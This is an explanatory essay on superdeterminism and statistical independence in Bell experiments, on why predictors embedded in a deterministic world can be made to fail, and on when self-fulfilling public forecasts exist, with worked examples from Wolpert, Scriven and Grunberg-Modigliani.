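Waegell and McQueen propose to call a theory superdeterministic if and only if it entails that random sampling systematically fails to produce representative samples, even when the sampling seems to have been done properly. They contrast this with an ordinary sampling error. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million Americans and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won by 62 per cent to 37. Nearly everyone in the sample was wealthy, and a better sampling method would have fixed the problem.

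Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, defines a proper sampling procedure as one that people have used many times on properties they can see, without ever finding an unexpected correlation. If someone shuffled a deck, dealt it face down into two piles and found all the red cards in one of them, she would stop trusting her shuffle. Statistical independence is the assumption that a procedure that has passed such tests also works for properties nobody can see.

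So the claim about samples is sound, for mice as well as photons. But it may be stricter than an experimenter needs, because the settings don't have to be perfectly independent, as long as the imperfection is small enough. In the toy model, if the hidden state contained the settings for only one pair in a hundred, *S* could not exceed 2.02, and a measured score of 2.8 would still count against local theories. Baas and Le Bihan also point to work by the physicists Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner, who showed how to use a Bell experiment to turn a weakly random sequence of settings into an almost perfectly random one.

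### Whether it would take a conspiracy

An experimenter can choose measurement settings using the digits of π or the letters in Act V of *Hamlet*. Chen objects that a superdeterministic theory must have the photons correlate with the settings in every case, although these methods seem to have nothing in common. Some physicists have chosen settings using light that left distant quasars billions of years ago, so any correlation between the settings and the particles would have to originate at least that long ago. This makes such a correlation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because any two events share some past if one goes back far enough.

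Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, replies that critics confuse correlation with causation. The experimenter chooses her settings however she likes, and what the particle does depends on the setting at the moment of measurement. Statistical independence can therefore fail without hidden variables causing her choice. In Hossenfelder's view, this sounds like a conspiracy only when someone insists on tracing events forwards from the Big Bang, including every step in the experimenter's brain.

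The hidden state can also extend beyond the particle. Hossenfelder and Palmer give the example of a newborn baby in a deterministic world. The baby's blood type is a fact about the baby, but whether the baby will one day climb Mount Everest is already settled by facts spread over much of the world.

Hossenfelder is right that the formula doesn't include a direction of cause. But the limit of 2 already allows each particle to respond to its own detector's setting. Exceeding that limit requires at least one particle's result to be correlated with the other detector's setting as well, and no signal can deliver that setting in time. A local theory must therefore explain this correlation by the shared past, whether the settings are chosen using π, *Hamlet* or quasars.

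Chen concludes that the laws or starting conditions of such a theory would probably be extremely complicated, which is a reason to think it unlikely before considering any evidence. One partial exception is a superdeterministic model by Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky. It has simple laws and a simple starting condition, but it places a copy of the entire universe at every point in space. They don't present it as a serious rival to standard theories.

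Waegell and McQueen keep the word "conspiratorial" and define it as applying to any theory that entails that experimenters are systematically deceived about which experiments they can do. In Chen's example, the experimenters have every reason to think they could have measured the first group of photons with the filters at 0 and 60 degrees, but they are wrong. By this definition every superdeterministic theory is conspiratorial, whether or not anything tampers with anyone's brain. That seems a fair description of the drawback of these theories, though a theory with this drawback could still be true.

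### An exception for quantum particles

Superdeterminists usually answer Maudlin by saying that their view doesn't undermine experiments on mice. Hossenfelder and Palmer argue that statistical independence is well supported for large, everyday systems, but that this doesn't show it holds for quantum particles, because classical physics fails for them.

Chen replies that researchers did not learn statistical independence from experience, because they must assume it to learn anything from an experiment, including one meant to test it. He accepts that independence could, without contradiction, fail for photons and hold for mice, but says nobody has explained why it would.

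Baas and Le Bihan take the objection further. Suppose a coin gives independent results in a drug trial. A physicist could use the same coin to choose settings in a Bell experiment. Either something prevents her from doing so, or the coin's results stop being independent when she uses it this way. They find both possibilities too contrived to take seriously.

Waegell and McQueen think this argument fails. Independence is a relation between a choice and a particular hidden state, so the same series of coin tosses could be correlated with the hidden states of photons but not with how patients respond to a drug. This seems correct, and it makes the exception for quantum particles at least coherent. They add that superdeterminists ought to supply the mechanism, because the whole scientific method is at stake.

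Andreoletti and Vervoort, two defenders of the exception, have sketched one, suggesting that the hidden variables belong to a final theory of everything, which would make the correlations undetectable in ordinary life. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, object that this theory doesn't exist yet. They argue that a theory's successes may justify calling it fundamental, but that its defenders can't assume it is fundamental to excuse its oddities. The criticism carries some weight because Hance has developed models of this kind with Hossenfelder and Palmer.

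Superdeterminism has yet to produce a confirmed new prediction or a practical application. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, compares superdeterminists with physicists who keep statistical independence and accept that the particles share a non-classical connection. Their approach helped to produce quantum teleportation, a way of transferring a particle's state to a distant particle. Kitajima doesn't treat superdeterminism's lack of results as a refutation, and Waegell and McQueen call the programme "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific, since its supporters have only begun to build toy models.

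### Uncaused or uncorrelated

The new definition of superdeterminism is disputed. Waegell and McQueen count any systematic failure of statistical independence as superdeterminism, whether it comes from finely tuned starting conditions, a gigantic fluke, or laws that forbid certain combinations of settings and hidden states. Their definition does not require determinism, since a fluke can happen in a world with real chance. Cafiero and colleagues keep the older requirement that the theory be deterministic, and also require that the hidden state constrain the settings. If the settings instead affect the hidden state backwards in time, they call the theory retrocausal.

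In retrocausal theories, an experimenter's choice could have no cause in the system and still be correlated with it. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which sets out seven claims about quantum physics that cannot all be true, likewise mentions an approach that relaxes independence but still treats the measurement settings as coming from outside. Conversely, every event in the Galton board is caused, but the statistics are still those of independent events. Waegell accepts this for experimenters too. By his standard, two things in a deterministic theory can count as independent even if they share common causes.

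The assumption therefore requires the experimenter's choices to be uncorrelated, or very nearly so, with the sample. The choices can still have causes, and can even be predictable. Suppose a physicist takes her settings from a program that calculates random-looking digits from a starting number. Anyone who has that number can predict every setting she will use. A score of 2.8 is still evidence against local theories if she gives the number only to a colleague who has nothing to do with the particles. But if she gives it to the man who built the source, he can prepare each pair of particles to suit the settings she will use on it, and produce a score of 4.

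## Why a predictor inside the world can be made to fail

A forecast of the physicist's settings spoils her experiment only if it reaches the man who prepares the particles. Some forecasts reach the system they are about. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines what she calls a counterpredictive device, a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one. The device doesn't need free will. A programmer could write one in a few lines, and every step inside it could be deterministic.

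If the world is deterministic, Laplace's intelligence should be able to name the light that will come on in this box. But whichever colour it names, the box will show the other. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. They debated it mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, and Ismael's work has helped to revive the debate.

### A question with no right answer

Suppose a predictor learns the complete state of the universe at noon. At one o'clock it must print a prediction *P*, which is 0 for red and 1 for green. The box reads the printout, and at two o'clock it turns on a light, *A*, numbered in the same way. Because the box reverses whatever it reads,

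*A* = 1 − *P*

The prediction is correct only if

*P* = *A*

Together these give *P* = 1 − *P*, so *P* would have to be ½, but the box has no light for ½. More knowledge or a faster processor wouldn't help, because the predictor can only print 0 or 1, and both are wrong.

Without the one o'clock deadline, the task would not require a prediction, because a very fast predictor could wait until the box no longer had time to react and then announce what was about to happen.

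Announcing a prediction doesn't always make it fail. A box with two lights can respond to a prediction in only four ways: always show red, always show green, copy the prediction, or reverse it. Only the reversing box leaves the predictor without a correct answer, and any prediction about the copying box comes true. Whether a correct answer exists is also a question for public forecasts, which can usually take many more than two values.

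In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a book of life, which describes everything a person will do and stays accurate even though she reads it. Such a book could exist in a deterministic world. But whenever she read about something she had yet to do, she would still have to do it, perhaps because she already wanted to. If she were determined and able to falsify even one page, the book could not exist. Goldman's example shows that someone could read a true account of her own future, but it doesn't show how to write one for a reader who wants to prove it wrong.

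### Three equations and two unknowns

Let *U* be the state of the universe at noon. In a deterministic world it settles both what the predictor prints and which light comes on:

*P* = *g*(*U*)

*A* = *h*(*U*)

Here *g* and *h* stand for whatever the laws of nature make of that state. Now add an external predictor, outside the universe, whose own prediction is *Q*. It succeeds if

*Q* = *A*

That makes three equations for three unknowns, *P*, *A* and *Q*. They always have a solution, because the first two determine *P* and *A*, and *Q* can take whatever value *A* has.

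The embedded predictor has to satisfy *P* = *A* instead. There are still three equations but now only two unknowns, and the first two equations determine both. The third may hold, but nothing guarantees it. For example, if the first two equations give *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, a third equation requiring *x* = *y* can't be satisfied.

The embedded predictor has one unknown fewer because its prediction is an event in the universe. The laws determine what ink is on the paper at one o'clock, and that ink has effects. Nothing in the universe can react to the external prediction, *Q*. A box that reversed *Q* would require *A* = 1 − *A*, which no state of the light can satisfy.

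The world is still deterministic. Suppose the predictor is programmed to print 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. It looks for one, fails and prints 0. The box reads 0 and turns on the green light. Only one course of events was possible, and the external predictor predicts it correctly, with *Q* = 1. So does a bystander in the same room who knows the program and keeps quiet. The predictor could also work out that it was about to print 0 and that the box would then show green. But if it had been programmed to print 1 instead, the box would have shown red.

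Determinism therefore guarantees *external predictability*, meaning that a predictor outside the universe could in principle forecast everything in it. It doesn't guarantee *embedded predictability*, meaning that some part of the universe could do the same. The bystander correctly models a predictor, its prediction and the effect of that prediction as one system. The hydrologist can model the farmer in the same way, and a contrary farmer can't make his forecast of her fail as long as it doesn't reach her.

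### Predictions that nobody announces

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued that a predictor can be made to fail even when the prediction is kept secret. He considered a predictor who tries to infer from some information which of several options a person will choose. The chooser is rational and cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between her best and worst options. She also knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it.

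Suppose the information implies that she will take a certain option. The predictor, being rational, draws that conclusion. She makes the same calculation, realises what he has concluded and takes a different option, so the information implied something false. Scriven inferred that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about her choice. He thought this was worse for the predictor than the ordinary risk of announcing a forecast, because a forecast can still be made in secret, but this one cannot be made at all.

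One objection was that Scriven had assumed the chooser could always do the opposite. He answered with an experiment on himself. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, yet no announcement has ever stopped him from doing the opposite. A machine could do the same, and Scriven noted that the contrary motive is simple to program. He concluded that determinism doesn't imply that every system is predictable in principle.

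Scriven also had to deal with an onlooker who can predict the chooser because he knows she is contrary. He answered that she could defeat the onlooker too, if she knew what the onlooker knew. But he acknowledged that she can falsify at most one fewer differing predictions than she has options. If one predictor predicts red and another predicts green, a box that must light one or the other will prove one of them right.

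In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson questioned whether the predictor and the chooser could both have enough time to finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor must work out the result of her calculation. But she is calculating what he will conclude, so each must work through the other's calculation. Giving one side more time gives the other more to work out, and there may be no pair of time limits that lets both finish.

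This objection defeats Scriven's argument as he stated it. If the chooser is deterministic, complete information about her and her surroundings implies what she will do. Scriven concludes that it implies nothing about her choice, so one of his other assumptions must be false, most likely the assumption that both the predictor and the chooser can finish calculating. He equated what the information implies with what the predictor can deduce from it before the choice, but information can imply an answer that neither person can reach in time.

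The objection doesn't help a predictor who must announce his forecast, because the box only reads one digit and reverses it, without calculating anything about him. Ismael makes the same point when she says that causal order is what matters, since the machine acts after reading the predictor's answer, however fast he produces it.

A modest version of Scriven's claim also survives. Suppose the predictor is a deterministic program, and the chooser is a faster computer with a copy of the program and its data. The chooser runs the copy to find out what the original will predict, then does the opposite. This works even if the original program is isolated and nobody tells the chooser the prediction. The choice still depends on the prediction because both come from the same program and data.

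### Whether the predictor lacks information

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor fails because it can never know enough about itself to predict its own future. It would have to describe its own act of describing, like a map of a room that shows the map lying on the table, with a smaller map drawn on it, and so on. He also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent mathematical system of a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency. He imagined asking a computer whether it will be able, at some later time, to settle whether the information it then holds is consistent. He argued that because the computer can't settle the later question, it can't predict now what it will do when that question comes up.

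The argument from Gödel is flawed because an engineer could build the computer to print an error message whenever anyone asked it a question about mathematics, and the computer could easily predict that message. The argument about self-description is better, but it applies only to predictors that must describe themselves completely. The box with two lights defeats even a predictor that has unlimited memory and has described everything.

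Ismael gives a different reason why nothing inside the world could be Laplace's intelligence. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because some body that isn't on the list might be exerting a force. The predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and it can't learn this by adding more entries. The difficulty is more definite in special relativity, because no signal travels faster than light. A flash of light that reaches the box at half past one can affect what the box does at two, but no signal from the flash could have reached the predictor by one. The predictor might have heard that someone was planning a flash, but someone else could have cancelled the plan, and news of that might also arrive too late.

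Ismael supports this with a comparison to time travel. The philosopher John Earman described a rocket that launches a probe into the past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival. Launching the probe would trigger the sensor and prevent the launch, while not launching it would leave the sensor untriggered and cause the launch. Stories like this avoid contradiction only if some accident intervenes every time, as when a time traveller who means to kill his grandfather slips on a banana peel. In a deterministic world, a predictor with the complete state of the universe would in effect be giving the box information from the future. No law of ordinary physics ensures that such an accident always happens, so Ismael concludes that the mistake was to suppose that a predictor could have such complete information.

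That is a good reason not to expect a perfect predictor, but it doesn't explain why the box is so hard to predict. The silent bystander's information is no more complete than the predictor's, yet he can name the right light almost every time. Ismael attributes the failure to interference. Every route from the predictor's data to the light passes through the printout, so the predictor supplies the input that makes its own prediction fail.

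In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that a predictor doesn't need to know that its information is complete, because it could guess. He imagines a universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, with clearly labelled edges. A traveller there could visit every cell, work out the complete state at some past moment and guess that nothing lies beyond the edges. If the guess and the calculation are both right, the prediction should be too, yet the box will falsify it. It seems odd that a machine in the traveller's future could prevent her from guessing correctly about the past.

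Dorst's solution is to adopt a Humean view of laws of nature, on which laws summarise everything that ever happens rather than make it happen. The summary includes what the box does in response to a forecast, so a predictor whose forecast goes into the box can't have had the right summary. Dorst compares this to guessing a melody by playing a note on the piano, when the note itself changes the melody. But his solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, and he admits that this seems to conflict with some of our best physics.

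The equations suggest a simpler answer. The complete state at noon already settles what the predictor will print. If the predictor has guessed that state correctly and makes no mistakes, it will calculate that it is going to print one colour and that the box will show the other. Since that calculation is correct, it can't print the colour the box will show. So no machine can always find the truth about the box and also always print it, even if its guess about the past is correct, just as nobody can write down the number that she isn't writing down. Dorst mentions two philosophers, Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, who think this sort of logical impossibility needs no further explanation, and they seem to be right.

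### Why Jupiter is easier to predict

A prediction can succeed despite affecting the system it predicts if the effect is small enough. Gravity has unlimited range, so a computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit also pulls on Jupiter. But a ten-tonne computer on Earth pulls so weakly that in a century it would move the planet by less than the width of an atom. It also pulls about equally hard whichever orbit it predicts. So although Jupiter is not causally isolated from the astronomer, its position is prediction-independent for practical purposes, and she can leave her computer out of the calculation.

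Popper observed that completely separating a predictor from the system it predicts would take a one-way membrane that let information in but no influence out. No physical barrier works like that, so only an external predictor could be completely separate. Real predictors need only enough separation for the question at hand. The box with two lights removes even that much separation, because a few drops of ink determine which light comes on.

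Distance does not always keep a prediction from affecting the system it describes. Scriven pointed out that predicting a comet's return might lead people to intercept the comet and destroy it. Nobody who read Clairaut's forecast in the 1750s could do that to Halley's comet, but the same calculation could fail to be prediction-independent if its readers had rockets that could reach the comet.

### Wolpert's theorem

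The box is only one case. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, the physicist Wolpert (2017) proves that, whatever the laws of a universe, every predictor inside it has something it can't be sure of predicting correctly.

Let *U* now be the set of all the possible histories of a universe, each covering the whole of space and time. An *inference device* is a pair of functions, *X* and *Y*, defined on those histories. *X*(*u*) is how the device is set up in history *u*, including any question that someone has asked it. *Y*(*u*) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Let Γ be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values, such as the colour of a light at two o'clock. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*)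 = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 if not.

A device infers a feature if, for each question of the form "Is the feature's value γ?", some setup of the device guarantees the right answer. Wolpert proved that for any device, there is a feature it does not infer.

To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer, *Y*. If the device inferred this feature, some setup would guarantee the right answer to the question "Is your answer no?" In any history with that setup, the device would have to answer yes if its answer was no, and no if its answer was yes. So *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible when *Y* is 1 or −1. This is a diagonal argument, which applies something to itself and then reverses it. The failure can also extend to something outside the device. In the box with two lights, if the light always does the reverse of *Y*, the device can't infer the light either.

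The theorem holds however much memory or speed the device has, and even if it could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. It also holds whether the device answers before or after the event, and even if someone has already given it the right value. The proof does require the answer to be part of the universe's history, so it doesn't apply to an external predictor. It also requires inference to mean a guarantee, so a predictor that is right in 999 histories out of 1,000 doesn't infer anything in Wolpert's sense, even though most people would find it useful.

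The theorem guarantees only that each device fails on at least one question, which may be one nobody wants answered. Adding a second device for the questions the first fails on, and an overseer to choose between them, would not eliminate failure. The combined system is itself a device that gives answers, so the same proof applies to it.

Wolpert's other main result concerns whether two devices, Alice and Bob, can infer each other's answers. He assumes that any setup of Alice can occur together with any setup of Bob. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, some setup of hers guarantees that her answer matches his. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, some setup of his guarantees that his answer is the opposite of hers. If both setups occurred together, the answers would have to be both the same and different, so at most one device can infer the other. The result depends on the assumption about setups,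 which resembles exogenous choice because neither device's setup restricts the other's. Without that assumption, two devices can sometimes infer each other.

Despite these results, a prediction can sometimes allow for its own effects. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a forecast of a person's future can't take account of her learning the forecast. He says adaptive control theory, which engineers use to design machines that adjust to their own results, shows the claim to be false. An embedded predictor fails when something reverses its answer, but many reactions to a prediction don't reverse it.

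### An experiment that contains its own forecaster

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of argument into a design for a laboratory experiment. They start with any deterministic program that reads a description of an experiment and predicts, by a fixed deadline, which of two detectors will click. They then design an experiment whose controller runs a copy of the program on a description of that same experiment, reads the forecast, and adjusts the apparatus to send a single photon to the detector the program did not predict.

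The most difficult step in the proof is giving the experiment a complete description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can always obtain and use its own full description. The forecast then names one of the two detectors and the photon goes to the other, so the forecast is wrong in either case. Because the program is deterministic, running it elsewhere and keeping the result secret gives the same wrong answer, as happened with the program in the vault.

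Wani and colleagues add that a program using random numbers would also fail with certainty. That is true only of the forecast made inside the experiment, because another run of the same program outside it could produce a different forecast that is right by luck.

The photon isn't essential. As Wani and colleagues say, the obstacle comes from computation and not from quantum physics, so an ordinary computer could do the same thing with two lights. They propose blocking only the path from the description of the current experiment, through the predictor, to a control that affects the result. Engineers can keep ordinary sensor feedback and still use the forecast to plan the next experiment. A predictor can therefore be part of the apparatus, and even influence what happens later, without being made to fail in this way.

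### Observers made of particles

In all of these cases, something reacts to a prediction or to a copy of it. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) finds limits on what an observer can learn even when nothing reacts to predictions. Its model is a simplified, deterministic classical physics in which every particle has an exact position and momentum. The observer is itself made of particles, and it learns about an object by interacting with it, which leaves a record in those particles.

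The limits arise, for example, when an observer measures the position *q* and momentum *p* of one particle, the object, using two other particles as pointers. Both pointers start at position 0, but their momenta, *k*₁ and *k*₂, are unknown. The first pointer interacts with the object and moves to position *q*. In this physics the pointer also affects the object, whose momentum becomes *p* − *k*₁. The second pointer then records that new momentum, and this interaction shifts the object's position to *q* + *k*₂.

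| After both interactions | Position | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| First pointer | *q* | *k*₁ |
| Second pointer | *p* − *k*₁ | *k*₂ |
| Object | *q* + *k*₂ | *p* − *k*₁ |

Suppose only the pointers' positions count as the observer's record. The observer then knows the object's original position, but not its original momentum, because it doesn't know *k*₁. It knows the object's current momentum, but not its current position, because it doesn't know *k*₂. In each case, it has learned half of the object's variables. Gonda and colleagues prove that no interaction allowed in their model lets such an observer do better. The limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model isn't quantum.

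If the record also includes the pointers' momenta, the observer can work out the object's position and momentum both before and after the interactions, but the interactions change them. Scientists often want a repeatable measurement, one that would give the same result if made again immediately. Gonda and colleagues prove that for repeatable measurements the limit of one half applies again, even for an observer whose record includes its own complete state. The limit doesn't apply if the pointers' starting momenta are known exactly. If both are zero, for example, the interactions don't change the object, and the pointers' final positions give both *q* and *p*.

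Gonda and colleagues say that prediction is generally more limited than retrodiction, which is inference about the past. In their main results, the difference appears when nothing is known about the observer's starting state. Such an observer can still learn about the past by swapping states with the object. Its particles then carry the object's old state, and if its record is complete, it knows everything about that state. But the object now carries the observer's old state, which nobody knew.

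No other interaction would help the observer predict. Suppose the object and the observer each have nine possible states, which makes 81 combinations. A reversible interaction only rearranges these combinations, so all of them are still possible afterwards. Whatever state the observer ends up in, the object could be in any of its nine. To know the object's present state, the observer needs the same information in the object and in its own record at once, and it can't create that match from two completely unknown states. To know the object's past state, the observer needs only one copy, which it can take from the object.

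Partial knowledge of the starting state removes this disadvantage, and complete knowledge removes the limits altogether. But the predictor facing the box with two lights would have no correct answer to print at one o'clock, even if it knew everything about the universe at noon.

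## When a public forecast can still come true

A public forecaster usually has far more answers to choose from than the predictor facing the box with two lights. An economist can name any price for next year's wheat. But suppose he predicts a glut and a fall in price, and the farmers believe him. Many of them plant something else, the glut never comes, and the price may even rise. The philosopher Roger Buck used this case in 1963 to illustrate *reflexive prediction*, a prediction that becomes more or less likely to come true because someone makes or announces it.

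If the economist published a corrected price to allow for the farmers' reaction, they would react to that price too, and he would have to correct it again, and so on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that made it wrong.

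### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern with a theorem, and Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections the same year. All three asked whether some forecast would come true even after people had reacted to it, rather than trying to follow the corrections to the end.

Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters move towards whichever candidate they expect to lose, so every point by which her forecast share exceeds 50 costs her 0.4 points. If the forecaster announces a share *p*, she gets

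*f*(*p*) = 0.75 − 0.4*p*

If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the outcome is 51 per cent. Announcing 55 per cent, which would have been right if it had been kept secret, leads to 53 per cent. Announcing about 53.6 per cent leads to an outcome of about 53.6 per cent. This forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches the outcome after people have heard it and reacted.

Prediction-independence fails in this election, but a forecaster who only wants to be right needs just one *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*.

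Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a condition under which at least one public forecast must come true. In the one-dimensional case, *f*(*p*) is the outcome when the published forecast is *p*, and both are numbers from 0 to 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, then *f*(*p*) = *p* for at least one *p*.

To prove it, let *g*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *p*. At 0, *g* equals *f*(0), which can't be negative. At 1, *g* equals *f*(1) − 1, which can't be positive. Because *g* is continuous, it must equal zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. On a graph, a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal where *f*(*p*) = *p*. The full theorem covers several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

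### Correcting and calculating

The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point. One method is to keep correcting the forecast. The forecaster considers 60 per cent, works out that publishing it would produce 51, considers 51 instead, and so on. The table shows what happens in the election above and in one whose voters are more contrary, with *f*(*p*) = 1.35 − 1.5*p*. A vote share must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so any result outside that range becomes the nearer limit.

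| Correction | *f*(*p*) = 0.75 − 0.4*p* | *f*(*p*) = 1.35 − 1.5*p* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 53.7% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 53.6% | 100% |
| 7 | 53.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 100% |

In the first election, each corrected forecast falls on the opposite side of the fixed point from the previous one, with an error 0.4 times as large. In the second, the error grows by half with each correction until the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent for ever. The second election still has a fixed point, at 54 per cent, because announcing that forecast produces that result.

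Buck thought a correct public forecast was possible if the corrections converged, because the forecaster would then catch up with the public after a series of failures. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem, though they called his mistake "admittedly tempting". The corrections don't have to converge. In the second election they never would, but a forecaster who knows *f* can solve *p* = 1.35 − 1.5*p* before publishing anything and correctly forecast 54 per cent.

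Convergence does matter to a forecaster who doesn't know *f* and has to learn from published mistakes. He can improve his chances of converging by correcting only part of each error. If he moves halfway towards each result in the second election, his forecasts go from 60 to 52.5, then 54.4, then 53.9. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds the same pattern in a model where members of the public revise their own expectations after each error. When everyone tends to do the opposite of what they expect others to do, the group swings back and forth for ever if they revise fully, but settles if they revise partially.

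### What the forecaster has to know

Palacio-Vera's main objection to the 1954 theorem is that it requires the forecaster to know too much. To calculate the fixed point, the forecaster must know the public's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private forecast, one that the public never hears. They argued that anyone who can do this must know how people form expectations and act on them, and concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in private forecasting.

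That argument seems incomplete. A pollster who asks 10,000 people how they will vote may have an excellent private forecast but no idea how those people would react to reading it.

The size of the error this ignorance causes depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Suppose the forecaster in the first election announces 53.6 per cent, but voters react only half as strongly as he thought. The candidate gets 54.3 per cent, so he misses by less than a point. If he makes the same mistake with the more contrary voters, he announces 54 per cent and she gets 57, so he misses by three points.

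A system can also have too many fixed points. Suppose voters favour the candidate who is forecast to win. Starting from 50 per cent, a candidate's share rises by 1.5 points for each point the forecast is above 50 and falls by 1.5 for each point it is below, but always stays between 20 and 80 per cent. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would all come true. Her result then depends on which of these the forecaster publishes, so a correct forecast is poor evidence that he understood the voters.

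Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". Bank depositors are an example, since each wants to withdraw if the others will. In a group of only trackers, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, even if the forecaster had no basis for it. This no longer holds when belief is only partial. Palacio-Vera gives a case in which the outcome is always half of what the forecaster announces, and says that no public forecast can then be correct, although strictly a forecast of zero would be.

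### Jumps

Now suppose the voters behave like a counterpredictive device, so that the predicted winner always loses. The candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote if the forecast puts her above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise. The function *f* jumps from 55 to 45 at a forecast of 50, without passing through the values between, so no forecast comes true.

Contrary voters don't always cause a jump. If *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, every predicted winner still loses, but the margin shrinks as the forecast approaches 50 per cent, and a forecast of an exact tie comes true.

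Jumps in the response to a forecast often arise because people react alike. Suppose every driver in a town will use a bridge unless a traffic service forecasts that more than half of them will. If the forecast is 50 per cent or less, everyone uses the bridge, and if it is higher, nobody does, so no forecast can come true. Now suppose the drivers differ in how high a forecast they will tolerate, with limits spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Each extra percentage point in the forecast then puts off another 1 per cent of drivers, and a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) notes the same difficulty with identical users, but also proves that, under its assumptions, there is a self-fulfilling way to forecast total use.

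Whether a public forecast can come true also depends on its form. In *When Models Interact with their Subjects*, Vural (2011) simulated 10,000 people, each of type A or type B. A researcher repeatedly sampled 500 of them and published which type was in the majority, and about 5 per cent of the population heard each report. When those people joined the reported majority, everyone eventually became the same type. When they left it, the population hovered around an even split, and each report helped make itself false. A report that the split was about even would have stayed roughly true, but the researcher could only name a majority.

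In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that real votes don't meet Brouwer's condition, because voters come in whole numbers. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) illustrates this with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10 per cent. Suppose these voters follow the first election's formula as closely as ten people can, rounding half a vote up to a whole one. Announcing 50 per cent produces six votes, announcing 60 per cent produces five, and no other forecast is exactly right either.

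So Aubert was correct, but the best forecast misses by only one vote, and with this formula it would miss by at most one vote even in a city of a million. Øfsti and Østerberg raised the related objection that newspapers round their forecasts and readers ignore small differences. In the first election, announcing 53 per cent produces a result of 53.8, and announcing 54 produces 53.4. Both forecasts miss by less than one percentage point, which most pollsters would probably accept.

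Larger jumps are more serious. The sociologist Richard Henshel pointed out that shops charge $39.99 because many customers resist paying $40, so sales may fall suddenly at that price. He suspected that the 1954 theorem might be flawless but apply to no real cases. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but that critics doubt it often applies.

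A public forecast can still come true even when a small change in it would cause a large jump in the result. Suppose a small party needs 5 per cent of the vote to enter parliament. If the forecast is below 5 per cent, the party gets 3 per cent, because supporters don't want to waste their votes. Otherwise it gets 6 per cent. A forecast of either 3 or 6 per cent would come true. Only a downward jump, where a slightly higher forecast causes a much lower result, can make every possible forecast wrong.

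### Forecasts that reveal information

A public forecast can also reveal something about the data behind it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

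An invented example of a wheat market shows how more data can make things worse. The coming summer is equally likely to be wet or dry. If growers don't know which it will be, they plant the usual amount, and wheat sells for $4 after a wet summer and $8 after a dry one. If they do know, they plant less for a wet summer and more for a dry one, and wheat sells for $6 either way.

Suppose the forecaster knows the weather. If he announces different prices for wet and dry summers, growers can work out from his forecast which summer is coming, and the price will be $6 in both cases. So at least one of his forecasts is wrong. If he announces $6 in both cases, growers learn nothing, and the price is $4 or $8. But a forecaster who ignored the weather data and announced an average price of $6 would be right.

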